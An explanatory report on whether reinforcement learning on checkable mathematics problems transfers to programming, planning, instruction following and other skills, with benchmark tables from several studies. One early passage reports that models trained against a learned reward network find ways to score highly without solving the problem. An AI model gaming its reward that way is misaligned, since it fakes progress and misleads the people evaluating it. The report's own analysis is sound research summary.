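# Transfer from reinforcement learning on mathematics to general and agentic abilities

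## Training a language model on mathematics, and what counts as transfer

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Since 2024, developers have trained many of them by reinforcement learning, a method of trial, error and reward, on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. This training raises scores in mathematics. Some of the models also improve at programming, planning or following instructions, although their training problems involved none of these, while others lose skills. Researchers call such changes in other skills transfer. Transfer matters to anyone forecasting what a mathematically trained system will be able to do, and especially to anyone hoping to build one that is strong at mathematics and weak at everything else.

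### Pretraining, imitation and reward

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, and according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the text included a substantial amount of mathematics and code. Such text contains many worked solutions, so a pretrained model can often produce a correct one, but not reliably.

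Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next in many recipes. Developers train the model to reproduce written example solutions token by token. People can write the examples, though a stronger model often does. For *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-weight model solve a set of mathematics problems, discarded the solutions with wrong final answers, and trained a 14-billion-weight model on the rest.

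In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes its own solutions to problems, and a program rewards those whose results it verifies as correct. The method needs no example solutions. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which adapted an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, by replacing its scoring network, trained on human judgements, with a checking function. DeepSeek made the same choice, explaining that a model in training finds ways to get high scores from a neural network without solving the problem. Researchers call the training text in RLVR on-policy data because the model being trained writes it. A run that uses only mathematics problems is math-only RL.

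"Base model" here means the model before the training under study. That model may already have had other training after pretraining. For example, *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) began its math-only RL with models that had already gone through SFT on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. "Math-only" describes the problems in the RL stage, not any earlier training.

### Why mathematics came first

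Huan and colleagues point out that a mathematics problem is well posed and that its answer is often a single number or expression. A few lines of code can compare a numerical answer with the correct one. Programs can also be checked, by running them on test cases, but that takes far longer. Chen and colleagues measured about 3.9 seconds to check 1,024 mathematics answers and 552.4 seconds to check 1,024 programs, using 64 parallel processes in both cases. DeepSeek's main experiment involved about 5.3 million attempts (10,400 training steps with 512 attempts each). At the speeds Chen and colleagues measured, checking that many mathematics answers would take under six hours, and checking that many programs would take about 33 days.

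Automatic answer checking narrows what "mathematics" means in the research. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Chen and colleagues also dropped proofs, along with multiple-choice questions and problems in several parts, and ended with about 49,000 problems. The remaining problems are mostly exam and competition questions with short answers. The checker also ignores the reasoning, so a solution with a faulty step earns the full reward if its final answer is correct. Studies of RLVR still almost always reward only the final answer, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026).

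In principle, the method can also be used outside mathematics. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists code, formal logic, factual questions and games as other fields where a program can check whether an answer is right.

### One GRPO update, step by step

The common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. It scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model, seen as a rule for choosing the next token.)

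Suppose the model writes eight solutions to one problem, as in *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) and the early stages of Chen's runs. The solutions differ because the model samples its tokens at random according to their probabilities. If three reach the right answer, the checker gives those three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0.

The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation, which measures how far rewards typically lie from the mean, is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.484. GRPO then computes an advantage for each attempt, where *r* is the attempt's reward:

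$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, about −0.77. The values for the three correct and five wrong attempts sum to zero, so the update only shifts probability from some attempts to others.

Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. In the simplified form that Chen and colleagues used, the weights θ then move in the direction

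$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_i \sum_t A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

where *q* is the problem, *o* with index *i* is the *i*-th attempt, *t* counts its tokens, and π is the probability that the model gives a token after everything before it. In words: make each token of a right attempt somewhat more probable in its place, and each token of a wrong attempt somewhat less probable.

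An invented example shows roughly how much one update changes the model. Suppose the solution depends on an early choice between factorising and squaring, and the model factorises with probability 25%. Two of the eight attempts factorise and both succeed; six square, and one of those succeeds. The advantages for factorising add up to +2.58 and those for squaring to −2.58. If the scores of these two options were the only numbers to adjust, a step of size 0.1, averaged over the eight attempts, would raise the probability of factorising from 25% to about 26.2%. Squaring becomes less likely even though it led to the right answer once. The update also makes incidental features of the successful attempts more likely, such as a pause to check a result or a harmless mistake.

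The sizes of the advantages depend on the success rate. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so rare successes count heavily. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chen and colleagues encountered this as their models mastered the easier problems, so for the later stages they removed every problem the model solved in more than 6 of 16 attempts. GRPO also can't strengthen an approach that appears in none of the attempts.

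Two further parts of the full algorithm limit how far the model moves. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set limit in a single update, and a penalty term discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The penalty's coefficient varies widely, from 0.04 in DeepSeekMath to 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1 and zero in AceReason-Nemotron. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, larger drift from the starting model typically went with a lower average score across all benchmarks.

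Shao and colleagues showed that SFT fits the same formula, with a weight of +1 on every token and text that the model did not write. SFT therefore never penalizes the model's bad habits, and its examples may contain wording that the model would hardly ever produce.

With either method, the update changes weights that the model also uses to write code and answer letters, which is why training on mathematics can help or harm other skills.

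### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in February 2024 and used it to train a model with 7 billion weights. They sampled 64 attempts per question and still scored them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose moderately, from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported 74% accuracy for o1 on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The announcement described neither the algorithm nor the training problems. *Tulu 3*, which introduced the term RLVR, followed in November.

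DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and published its training recipe. For an experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 16 attempts per question and rule-based rewards. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Many later studies tried to reproduce or explain this result, but it is poor evidence about math-only RL because the training problems also covered code, science and logic.

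### What a higher score can mean

From here on, transfer means a change in score, positive or negative, on tasks of a kind absent from the training data. Shao and colleagues reported gains on Chinese mathematics problems after reinforcement learning on English ones and called those tests out-of-domain, but the gains do not count as transfer here because the problems are still mathematics. Forgetting is a decline in a skill that the base model had. Transfer and forgetting can happen in the same run. When the same team pretrained a small model on code and then on mathematics, its score on a broad knowledge test (MMLU) rose from 25.0% to 36.2%, while its score on a programming test (HumanEval) fell from 25.0% to 12.2%.

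Huan and colleagues proposed the Transferability Index for comparing models. It is the average relative gain outside mathematics, divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. A positive value means positive transfer if the mathematics score went up. The index is very sensitive to low starting scores. In their math-only RL run, a planning test went from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%, and a science test went from 42.6% to 57.7%, a relative gain of 35%. The planning test dominates any average of the two, so the individual scores are worth checking before the index.

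A rise in score, in mathematics or elsewhere, has at least three possible causes, and they call for different conclusions.

The model may have acquired a new skill and now solve problems that were beyond it before.

The trained model may instead have become more reliable at using a skill it learned in pretraining. For example, the base model might solve a problem in 5% of its attempts and the trained model in 75%. But given 64 attempts, the base model would have about a 96% chance of solving it at least once. Researchers therefore report Pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts, and compare the models at large N.

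Or the model may have learned to follow the answer format. Many checkers give zero to a correct number that isn't inside a box. In that case, training raises the score by teaching the model to put its answer in the box.

Answer format and similar factors can have large effects on scores. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post by a contributor to the study, describes one example. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, gained 15 points or more on a 500-problem version of MATH even when the reward was random or depended only on whether the response contained a box. Other popular open models, such as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, did not behave this way. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the gain must reflect something already in the model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu concluded from this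 and similar papers that a trained model should at least beat its own base model when the base model gets a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Comparisons without this baseline overstate what the training did, both in mathematics and elsewhere.

Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR creates new skills or only makes existing ones easier to reach. In DeepSeekMath, reinforcement learning improved majority-vote accuracy but not Pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts. Shao and colleagues concluded that the model had become more consistent but not more capable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models did better on a single attempt, but their base models did better when N was large. The algorithm may explain part of this. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a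 toy choice problem and found that it was biased towards options the starting policy was already more likely to choose, while a simpler algorithm was not.

On the other side, Chen and colleagues found that their trained models kept their lead from 64 attempts up to 1,024, and took this as a sign that some previously unsolvable problems had become solvable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues for gains beyond the base model. Sampling can't fully settle the question, since a model that fails 1,024 times might succeed on the next attempt.

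The distinction may hardly matter to a user, since a model that now writes working programs is useful either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants a model without the programming skill. If math-only RL mainly makes existing abilities easier to reach, the skill came from pretraining, and choosing the RL problems carefully will not remove it.

### The tests that recur

Six benchmarks appear again and again in the evidence.

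- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 15 problems per paper, each with a whole number as its answer.
- LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems from known dates, so that researchers can pick ones too recent for a model to have seen; test cases decide whether a program is correct.
- GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and most studies report its harder Diamond subset.
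- ACPBench consists of written questions about actions, their effects and plans. The model answers them without carrying anything out.
- IFEval measures obedience to instructions that a program can check, for instance that an email must have a title in double angle brackets.
- SWE-Bench Pro consists of long software-engineering jobs in real code repositories, where the model must change the code so that the project's tests pass.

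Only SWE-Bench Pro is an agentic task, in which the model takes many steps, acting through tools and responding to the results. A high ACPBench score shows that a model can reason about plans, which is weaker evidence that it can carry them out. After math-only RL, AIME measures how well the model does in the subject it was trained on, and the other five benchmarks test whether its gains extend beyond mathematics.

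## Supervised and reinforcement training compared on the same mathematics problems

Released models differ in size, pretraining and training problems, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of any single choice. A cleaner test is to train one copy of a base model by SFT and another by RL on the same mathematics problems, then test both on other subjects. Huan and colleagues ran that experiment in 2025. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using the same base model and a second one. In both studies, SFT harmed performance outside mathematics far more than RL did, but the studies disagree about whether RL did any harm.

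### The experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base

Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Two copies went through SFT on example solutions from a larger model of the same family, Qwen3-32B. One was trained on solutions from Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of reasoning before its reply, and the other on solutions from its non-thinking mode, in which it replies directly. The third copy went through math-only RL.

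SFT and RL each made about 1.5 passes through the problems. RL ran for 140 GRPO steps of 512 problems each, and with 16 attempts per problem the model wrote roughly 1.15 million solutions. The learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, was 50 times higher for SFT, so the runs differed in more than the source of the training text. The higher rate doesn't mean that SFT moved the weights 50 times as far, because the two methods compute updates of different sizes to begin with.

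The comparison then used twelve benchmarks, four each for mathematics, other reasoning, and tasks that need little reasoning. Several have not appeared earlier in this report. OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems, and HeadQA contains exam questions for healthcare specialists. CoQA asks questions in a running conversation about a passage. MC-TACO tests common sense about time, such as how long an event usually lasts, and HaluEval tests whether a model can spot made-up information. All scores are percentages.

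| Benchmark | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
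| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL raised the score on all twelve benchmarks. SFT on thinking-mode solutions came close to RL on AIME and MATH500 and slightly beat it on ACPBench, but it lowered the model's score on seven benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, the RL model gained 10.9 points without seeing any programming problems in training, while the thinking-mode SFT model lost 7.8. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, RL raised the score by less than a point, while SFT lowered it from 69.2% to 42.3%.

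The non-thinking SFT model helps to rule out the explanation that long chains of reasoning interfere with simple tasks. It was trained on direct teacher solutions, and its AIME scores barely rose, yet it lost as much on IFEval and nearly as much on HaluEval as the thinking-mode model. The direct solutions did clearly less harm only on MC-TACO.

### Recomputing the Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues condensed these scores with their Transferability Index. For each group of benchmarks *g*, they first take the average relative gain over the base model:

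$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

Here *B* with index *g* is the set of benchmarks in the group, and *R* is a model's score on benchmark *b*. The index for a group outside mathematics is then

$$\text{TI}_g = \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

The RL model's relative gains in mathematics are 328% on AIME 2024, 309% on AIME 2025, 45% on MATH500 and 21% on OlympiadBench, for an average of 176%. In the other-reasoning group they are 35% on GPQA, 37% on LiveCodeBench, 511% on ACPBench and 7% on HeadQA, for an average of 148%. Dividing 148 by 176 gives an index of about 84, slightly above the 79.6 the paper reports. A larger problem is that ACPBench accounts for most of the other-reasoning total. Without it, the group's average falls to 26% and the index to about 15.

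The same arithmetic for the SFT models shows how little the index can be trusted on its own:

| Model | Index for other reasoning, as printed | Recomputed | Recomputed without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 79.6 | 84 | 15 |
| SFT, thinking | 68.6 | 86 | −1 |
| SFT, non-thinking | 741.5 | 742 | −25 |

On the recomputed figures, thinking-mode SFT transfers to other reasoning as well as RL does, but without ACPBench it doesn't transfer at all. The non-thinking model has by far the highest index of the three because its gain in mathematics, the denominator, is so small. The index for tasks that need little reasoning has a similar weakness. For RL it is about 29, which matches the printed value, but it falls to about 5 without CoQA, where the base model scored only 10%.

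The paper also gives the RL model's average on other reasoning as 60.0, though the four scores average 51.0. This is probably an error, since the reported 5.1-point lead over SFT matches the individual scores. The 60.0 figure makes RL look almost 15 points better than thinking-mode SFT in this group, when the real difference is under 6.

None of this affects the main result, which is visible in the raw scores. RL raised scores on programming, science and medicine questions, while SFT clearly raised them on science but lowered them on programming. But the claim that RL transferred about 80% of its mathematical gain to other reasoning depends on one test with a strange baseline.

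Huan and colleagues compared a second matched pair with a broader training set. Other researchers had trained General-Reasoner by RL from the same Qwen base on 232,000 examples covering mathematics, chemistry, business and other subjects. Huan and colleagues trained an SFT counterpart on teacher solutions to the same examples. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the SFT version had an index of −56.6 and the RL version +38.9. Because mathematics was only part of the training, the pair is much stronger evidence about the two methods than about transfer from mathematics. It suggests that the damage from SFT isn't limited to training on mathematics.

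### The rerun on Qwen and Gemma

Cheng and colleagues took 48,000 mathematics problems from the original study and used nearly the same GRPO settings, but trained for 200 steps instead of 140. For SFT they used 40,000 correct solutions by Qwen3-32B and again made 1.5 passes over them. They ran both methods on Qwen3-14B-Base again and on Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-weight model that Google had instruction-trained before release. For Qwen they added a third run, which combined 5,000 programming problems with the mathematics.

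They also tested more skills, using 18 benchmarks in all. OMEGA is another mathematics test, while CodeContests and DELTA cover programming. ToolUse checks whether a model calls the right software tool with the right arguments in a fixed format, and Science tests scientific knowledge. WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest measure how accurately a model refuses harmful requests.

| Benchmark | Qwen base | Qwen RL | Qwen RL with code | Qwen SFT | Gemma base | Gemma RL | Gemma SFT |
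|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 25.2 | 31.4 | 48.7 | 17.4 | 21.8 | 23.9 |
| OMEGA | 11.4 | 17.7 | 25.1 | 21.3 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| CodeContests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 11.9 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
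| DELTA | 11.4 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| HeadQA | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.7 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 38.7 | 34.3 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Science | 42.2 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
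| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 29.4 | 21.0 | 24.7 | 3.9 | 27.3 | 25.6 | 6.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 74.0 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 48.9 |

Fourteen of these benchmarks are outside mathematics. On Qwen, math-only RL raised scores on eight of them and lowered six, while SFT raised four and lowered ten. On Gemma, RL raised four and lowered ten, and SFT lowered all fourteen. The average change across the fourteen was +3 points for RL on Qwen, +1 for RL on Gemma, −16 for SFT on Qwen and −26 for SFT on Gemma. RL's positive averages come mostly from CoQA, without which its average change is about +0.5 points on Qwen and −1 on Gemma.

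RL on mathematics left Qwen's average skill outside mathematics about the same. Qwen improved in programming contests, science questions and planning questions, but got worse at following instructions, spotting false statements, calling tools and refusing harmful requests. On WildGuardTest, for instance, its score fell from 74.0% to 66.3% after RL, a modest loss compared with the drop to 24.5% after SFT.

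Gemma gained little in mathematics from RL (2.0 points on MATH500, 2.5 on AIME 2024, and a slight loss on OMEGA), so its results provide limited evidence about transfer. Many of its scores on other tests changed by about a point. One exception was ToolUse, where Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6% while Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% after RL on the same problems. Qwen's loss on that test is therefore not a general effect of mathematical RL.

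Adding the 5,000 programming problems, a small share of the training set, raised Qwen's CodeContests score from 23.6% to 30.2%, as expected. Less predictably, its score also rose from 33.1% to 46.2% on AIME 2024 and from 66.1% to 72.1% on ACPBench. Its IFEval score fell further.

### What the low scores measure

Some scores fell too far for lack of knowledge to explain the drop. HaluEval asks for a "Yes" or a "No", so even random replies in the right form would score well above zero, but both SFT models scored exactly 0.0%. Presumably they rarely or never produced a reply that the scorer would accept, and the same applies to the two zeros on Science. Cheng and colleagues tested the SFT models with thinking enabled and capped replies on Science, ToolUse and the refusal tests at 4,096 tokens, so a model that has learned to write very long solutions may run out of tokens before it answers. HaluEval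 had a far higher cap, however, so length can't explain all of the falls.

If that reading is right, much of the forgetting under SFT is a loss of the ability to answer in the expected form. Users are still worse off, but the scores don't show whether the underlying knowledge is gone. Testing with a few worked examples in the prompt would give better evidence.

Cheng and colleagues found both kinds of failure in individual replies from the RL model. One ToolUse prompt asks for five facts about the physical characteristics of axolotls, with sources. The base model issued a single call to the right tool and got full credit. The RL model began with the same call, but it had become worse at stopping. It went on to ask for the tool's output, simulate further interaction and repeat its calls, and the grader marked the reply wrong.

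A HaluEval example looks more like a lapse in judgement. The background text dates *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844–1846, and the answer under review is that the magazine *First for Women* started first. The base model correctly replied that the answer contained false information, while the RL model accepted it, and both replies had the required form. One example can't show which kind of error is more common, though, and the base model was right only 35.8% of the time.

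### Where the two studies agree and where they part

Both studies found that RL on mathematics improved Qwen's programming, while SFT on the same subject worsened it. On LiveCodeBench the base models scored almost the same (29.7% and 29.4%). RL raised the scores to 40.6% and 35.3%, and SFT lowered them to 21.9% and 18.8%. In both studies, Qwen improved on science and planning questions under either method, but its scores on IFEval, HaluEval and CoQA fell heavily under SFT. A different team has now replicated these findings.

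The two experiments already disagree on mathematics. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, RL matched or beat SFT on every mathematics test. In the rerun, SFT scored 63.0% on AIME 2024 and RL scored 33.1%, although the RL run was longer than the original one. Sampling noise doesn't explain the low RL figure, because Cheng and colleagues measured it again with 1,024 attempts per problem and got 33.5%. The two recipes look nearly identical as described, and the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. Since the rerun's RL model learned less mathematics, its smaller gains in programming and science are unsurprising.

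The second disagreement is about forgetting under RL. Huan and colleagues saw small gains on IFEval (+0.8 points) and HaluEval (+5.0), but Cheng and colleagues' rerun with the same base model saw losses of 6.6 and 6.7 points. The rerun's other losses were on tests that the original study did not run, such as ToolUse and the refusal benchmarks. So the original finding that RL preserves general skills depended partly on which skills it tested. The rerun deserves more weight on this point because it covered more skills and a second base model.

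SFT also had different effects in the two studies. On MC-TACO, it lowered Qwen's score by 29.5 points in the first study and raised it by 16.7 in the second. After SFT on the same solutions, Gemma's scores fell on MC-TACO and on every other test outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues suspect that solutions by a Qwen teacher suit a Qwen student better. Gemma had also already been through instruction training, and its scores had further to fall. It scored 52.3% on CoQA before the mathematics training, compared with 11.8% for Qwen.

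### Why one base model scored 10.7% and 54.3%

The studies differ most in their ACPBench baselines, and this gap breaks the Transferability Index. Neither paper explains the gap, so the explanation below is inferred from their test setups.

Huan and colleagues ran only the multiple-choice questions through LLM-Harness, a widely used testing program, and took a single reply to each, always using the model's most probable next token. Cheng and colleagues also used the most probable token each time, but they put each question in the model's native chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and allowed up to 32,768 tokens for the answer.

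Qwen3-14B-Base's score of 10.7% on multiple-choice questions is hard to interpret as a measure of planning ability, since guessing among as many as nine options would score 11%. More likely, the model often gave no answer that the testing program recognized, and the chat template or the longer allowance fixed this in the rerun. The trained models' scores support this explanation because they were about the same in both studies (65.4% and 66.1% after RL, 68.6% and 61.8% after SFT), while the base model's score changed.

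Most of the rise from 10.7% to 65.4% would then come from learning to answer in the right form, with perhaps 10 points from a real but modest improvement in planning. In the rerun, RL gained 11.8 points and SFT 7.5. Replacing only the 10.7% in the original experiment with 54.3% lowers the index for other reasoning from 84 to about 14 for RL and from 86 to about 4 for SFT, which puts RL ahead.

The base model's scores in the two studies are within a point of each other on GPQA, LiveCodeBench and HaluEval. But the model scores 60.4% on MATH500 and 67.7% on MC-TACO in one study, and 75.5% and 50.0% in the other. A change of setup can shift scores on such tests by more than 10 points, so gains are comparable within a study but only loosely between studies.

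The index is unreliable in the rerun too. For the rerun's Qwen RL model, the index over CoQA, MC-TACO, IFEval and HaluEval is about 125, which would suggest that general skills improved more than mathematics did, but it falls to about −1 when CoQA is left out.

### One attempt against a thousand

Cheng and colleagues also measured Pass@N with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, which bears on the dispute over whether RL teaches new skills or makes existing ones more reliable. The table compares results for one attempt and for 1,024, before and after math-only RL. BoxNet is a task from Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning exercises.

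| Benchmark | Qwen, 1 attempt | Qwen, 1,024 attempts | Gemma, 1 attempt | Gemma, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
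| GPQA Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

In mathematics, RL mostly improved the model's accuracy on a single attempt, while the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts stayed flat or fell slightly. The AIME results at 1,024 attempts are very noisy because each year's set has only 30 problems. The fall on AIME 2024 comes from two counting problems that the RL model never solved. The Qwen base model had solved one of them three times and the other once in 1,024 attempts. The rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems. A statistical test gives p = 0.5 for either change, so neither is evidence of a real difference. The GPQA results at 1,024 attempts are also uninformative, because the questions are multiple-choice and guessing that many times will usually produce the right answer.

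The CodeContests result is the most relevant to transfer. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen's single-attempt score rose by 6 points, but the number of problems it could solve at all rose only from 238 to 240 out of 377. The RL model had become more likely to write a correct program for problems the base model could already solve. On this evidence, the training made Qwen more reliable at programming, but the ability itself came from pretraining.

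The BoxNet results suggest the opposite. Coverage at 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% for Qwen and nearly doubled for Gemma, even though Gemma's single-attempt score fell. But the base models rarely succeeded on this task, and more attempts might have produced the solutions they missed.

Training can also reduce the number of problems a model solves over many attempts in the subject it trains on. The Qwen run that included programming problems raised the single-attempt score on CodeContests to 31.6%, but the trained model solved only 228 problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. One problem that it stopped solving asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first, which makes the sum quick to compute. The trained model never solved it because all its programs ran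 out of time.

### Does supervised training always generalize worse?

In *SFT memorizes, RL generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues compared the two methods on arithmetic and navigation tasks, changing the written rules or the visual appearance of the tasks after training. According to a summary by Cheng and colleagues, models trained by RL with a reward for the outcome handled unfamiliar rules and images better than models trained by SFT. This is a narrower kind of generalization than transfer from mathematics to general and agentic abilities. Success at an arithmetic game under new rules doesn't imply that the model will write better programs. The result does fit the idea that SFT ties a model more closely to the particular examples it copied.

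In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the slogan. They trained models on long worked solutions and tracked their scores in other subjects, which first fell, then recovered and improved. A researcher who stops training early may therefore mistake the dip for the final result. The team also found that the quality of the solutions and the ability of the base model affect how well SFT generalizes.

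This objection applies to both experiments. Each stopped SFT after 1.5 passes through the data, about 138 updates in the study by Huan and colleagues and 117 in the one by Cheng and colleagues, who had set their learning-rate schedule for two full passes. Both may therefore have measured SFT near the bottom of its dip. However, the RL runs were also short, and a recovery from 22% to 66% on IFEval would be large. Nobody has yet published the obvious test, which is to repeat the comparison with the SFT runs extended until the scores outside mathematics stop changing.

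RL always used on-policy data and SFT always used another model's text, so the experiments changed the training signal and the source of the text at the same time. In the abstract of the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Huan and colleagues attribute the transfer to on-policy data, based on further experiments, whether the training signal is a reward or a supervised target. If that holds up, SFT on a model's own correct solutions should transfer much as RL does, and the losses in the SFT columns above come from training on another model's text.

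## Whether reinforcement learning on mathematics improves programming

In the paired experiments on Qwen3-14B-Base, math-only RL raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.9 points in one study and 5.9 in the other, while Gemma's score barely changed. Those runs were short. Other developers have trained models of 4 to 24 billion weights on one subject at a time, some for much longer, with conflicting results. Two math-only runs produced most of the programming gain that RL on programming problems did from the same starting point, but another cut a model's average programming score by more than half.

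### Models that already reasoned at length

Chen and colleagues started with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion weights that had already learned to write long solutions through SFT on text from DeepSeek-R1. They took mathematics problems from the public collections DeepScaleR and NuminaMath. They kept only problems where R1's majority answer over up to eight attempts matched the recorded answer, and dropped those R1 could solve in under 2,000 tokens. During the math-only stage, they raised the length limit on the models' attempts from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. They then ran code-only RL on 8,520 contest problems.

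| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, start | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| 7B, after math-only RL | 65.9 | 52.5 | 44.4 | 37.6 |
| 7B, after code-only RL as well | 66.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 44.1 |
| 14B, start | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 47.9 |
| 14B, after math-only RL | 76.6 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 50.9 |
| 14B, after code-only RL as well | 75.7 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 54.9 |

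The v5 problems date from August 2024 to February 2025, and the v6 problems from the three months after that. Training on mathematics alone raised the v5 score by 6.8 points for the smaller model and 5.5 for the larger one. The gains on the v6 problems were about half as large. Mathematics accounted for 35% to 69% of the two stages' combined improvement, depending on the model and the problem set. That share may overstate the contribution of mathematics, since whichever stage comes first gets the easier gains.

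The paper's main comparison gives slightly different figures for math-only RL, with a LiveCodeBench v5 score of 58.9 for the 14B model and higher AIME scores for both models. Those AIME scores are identical to those of the released models, which had also trained on code, so the stage-by-stage results are safer to rely on.

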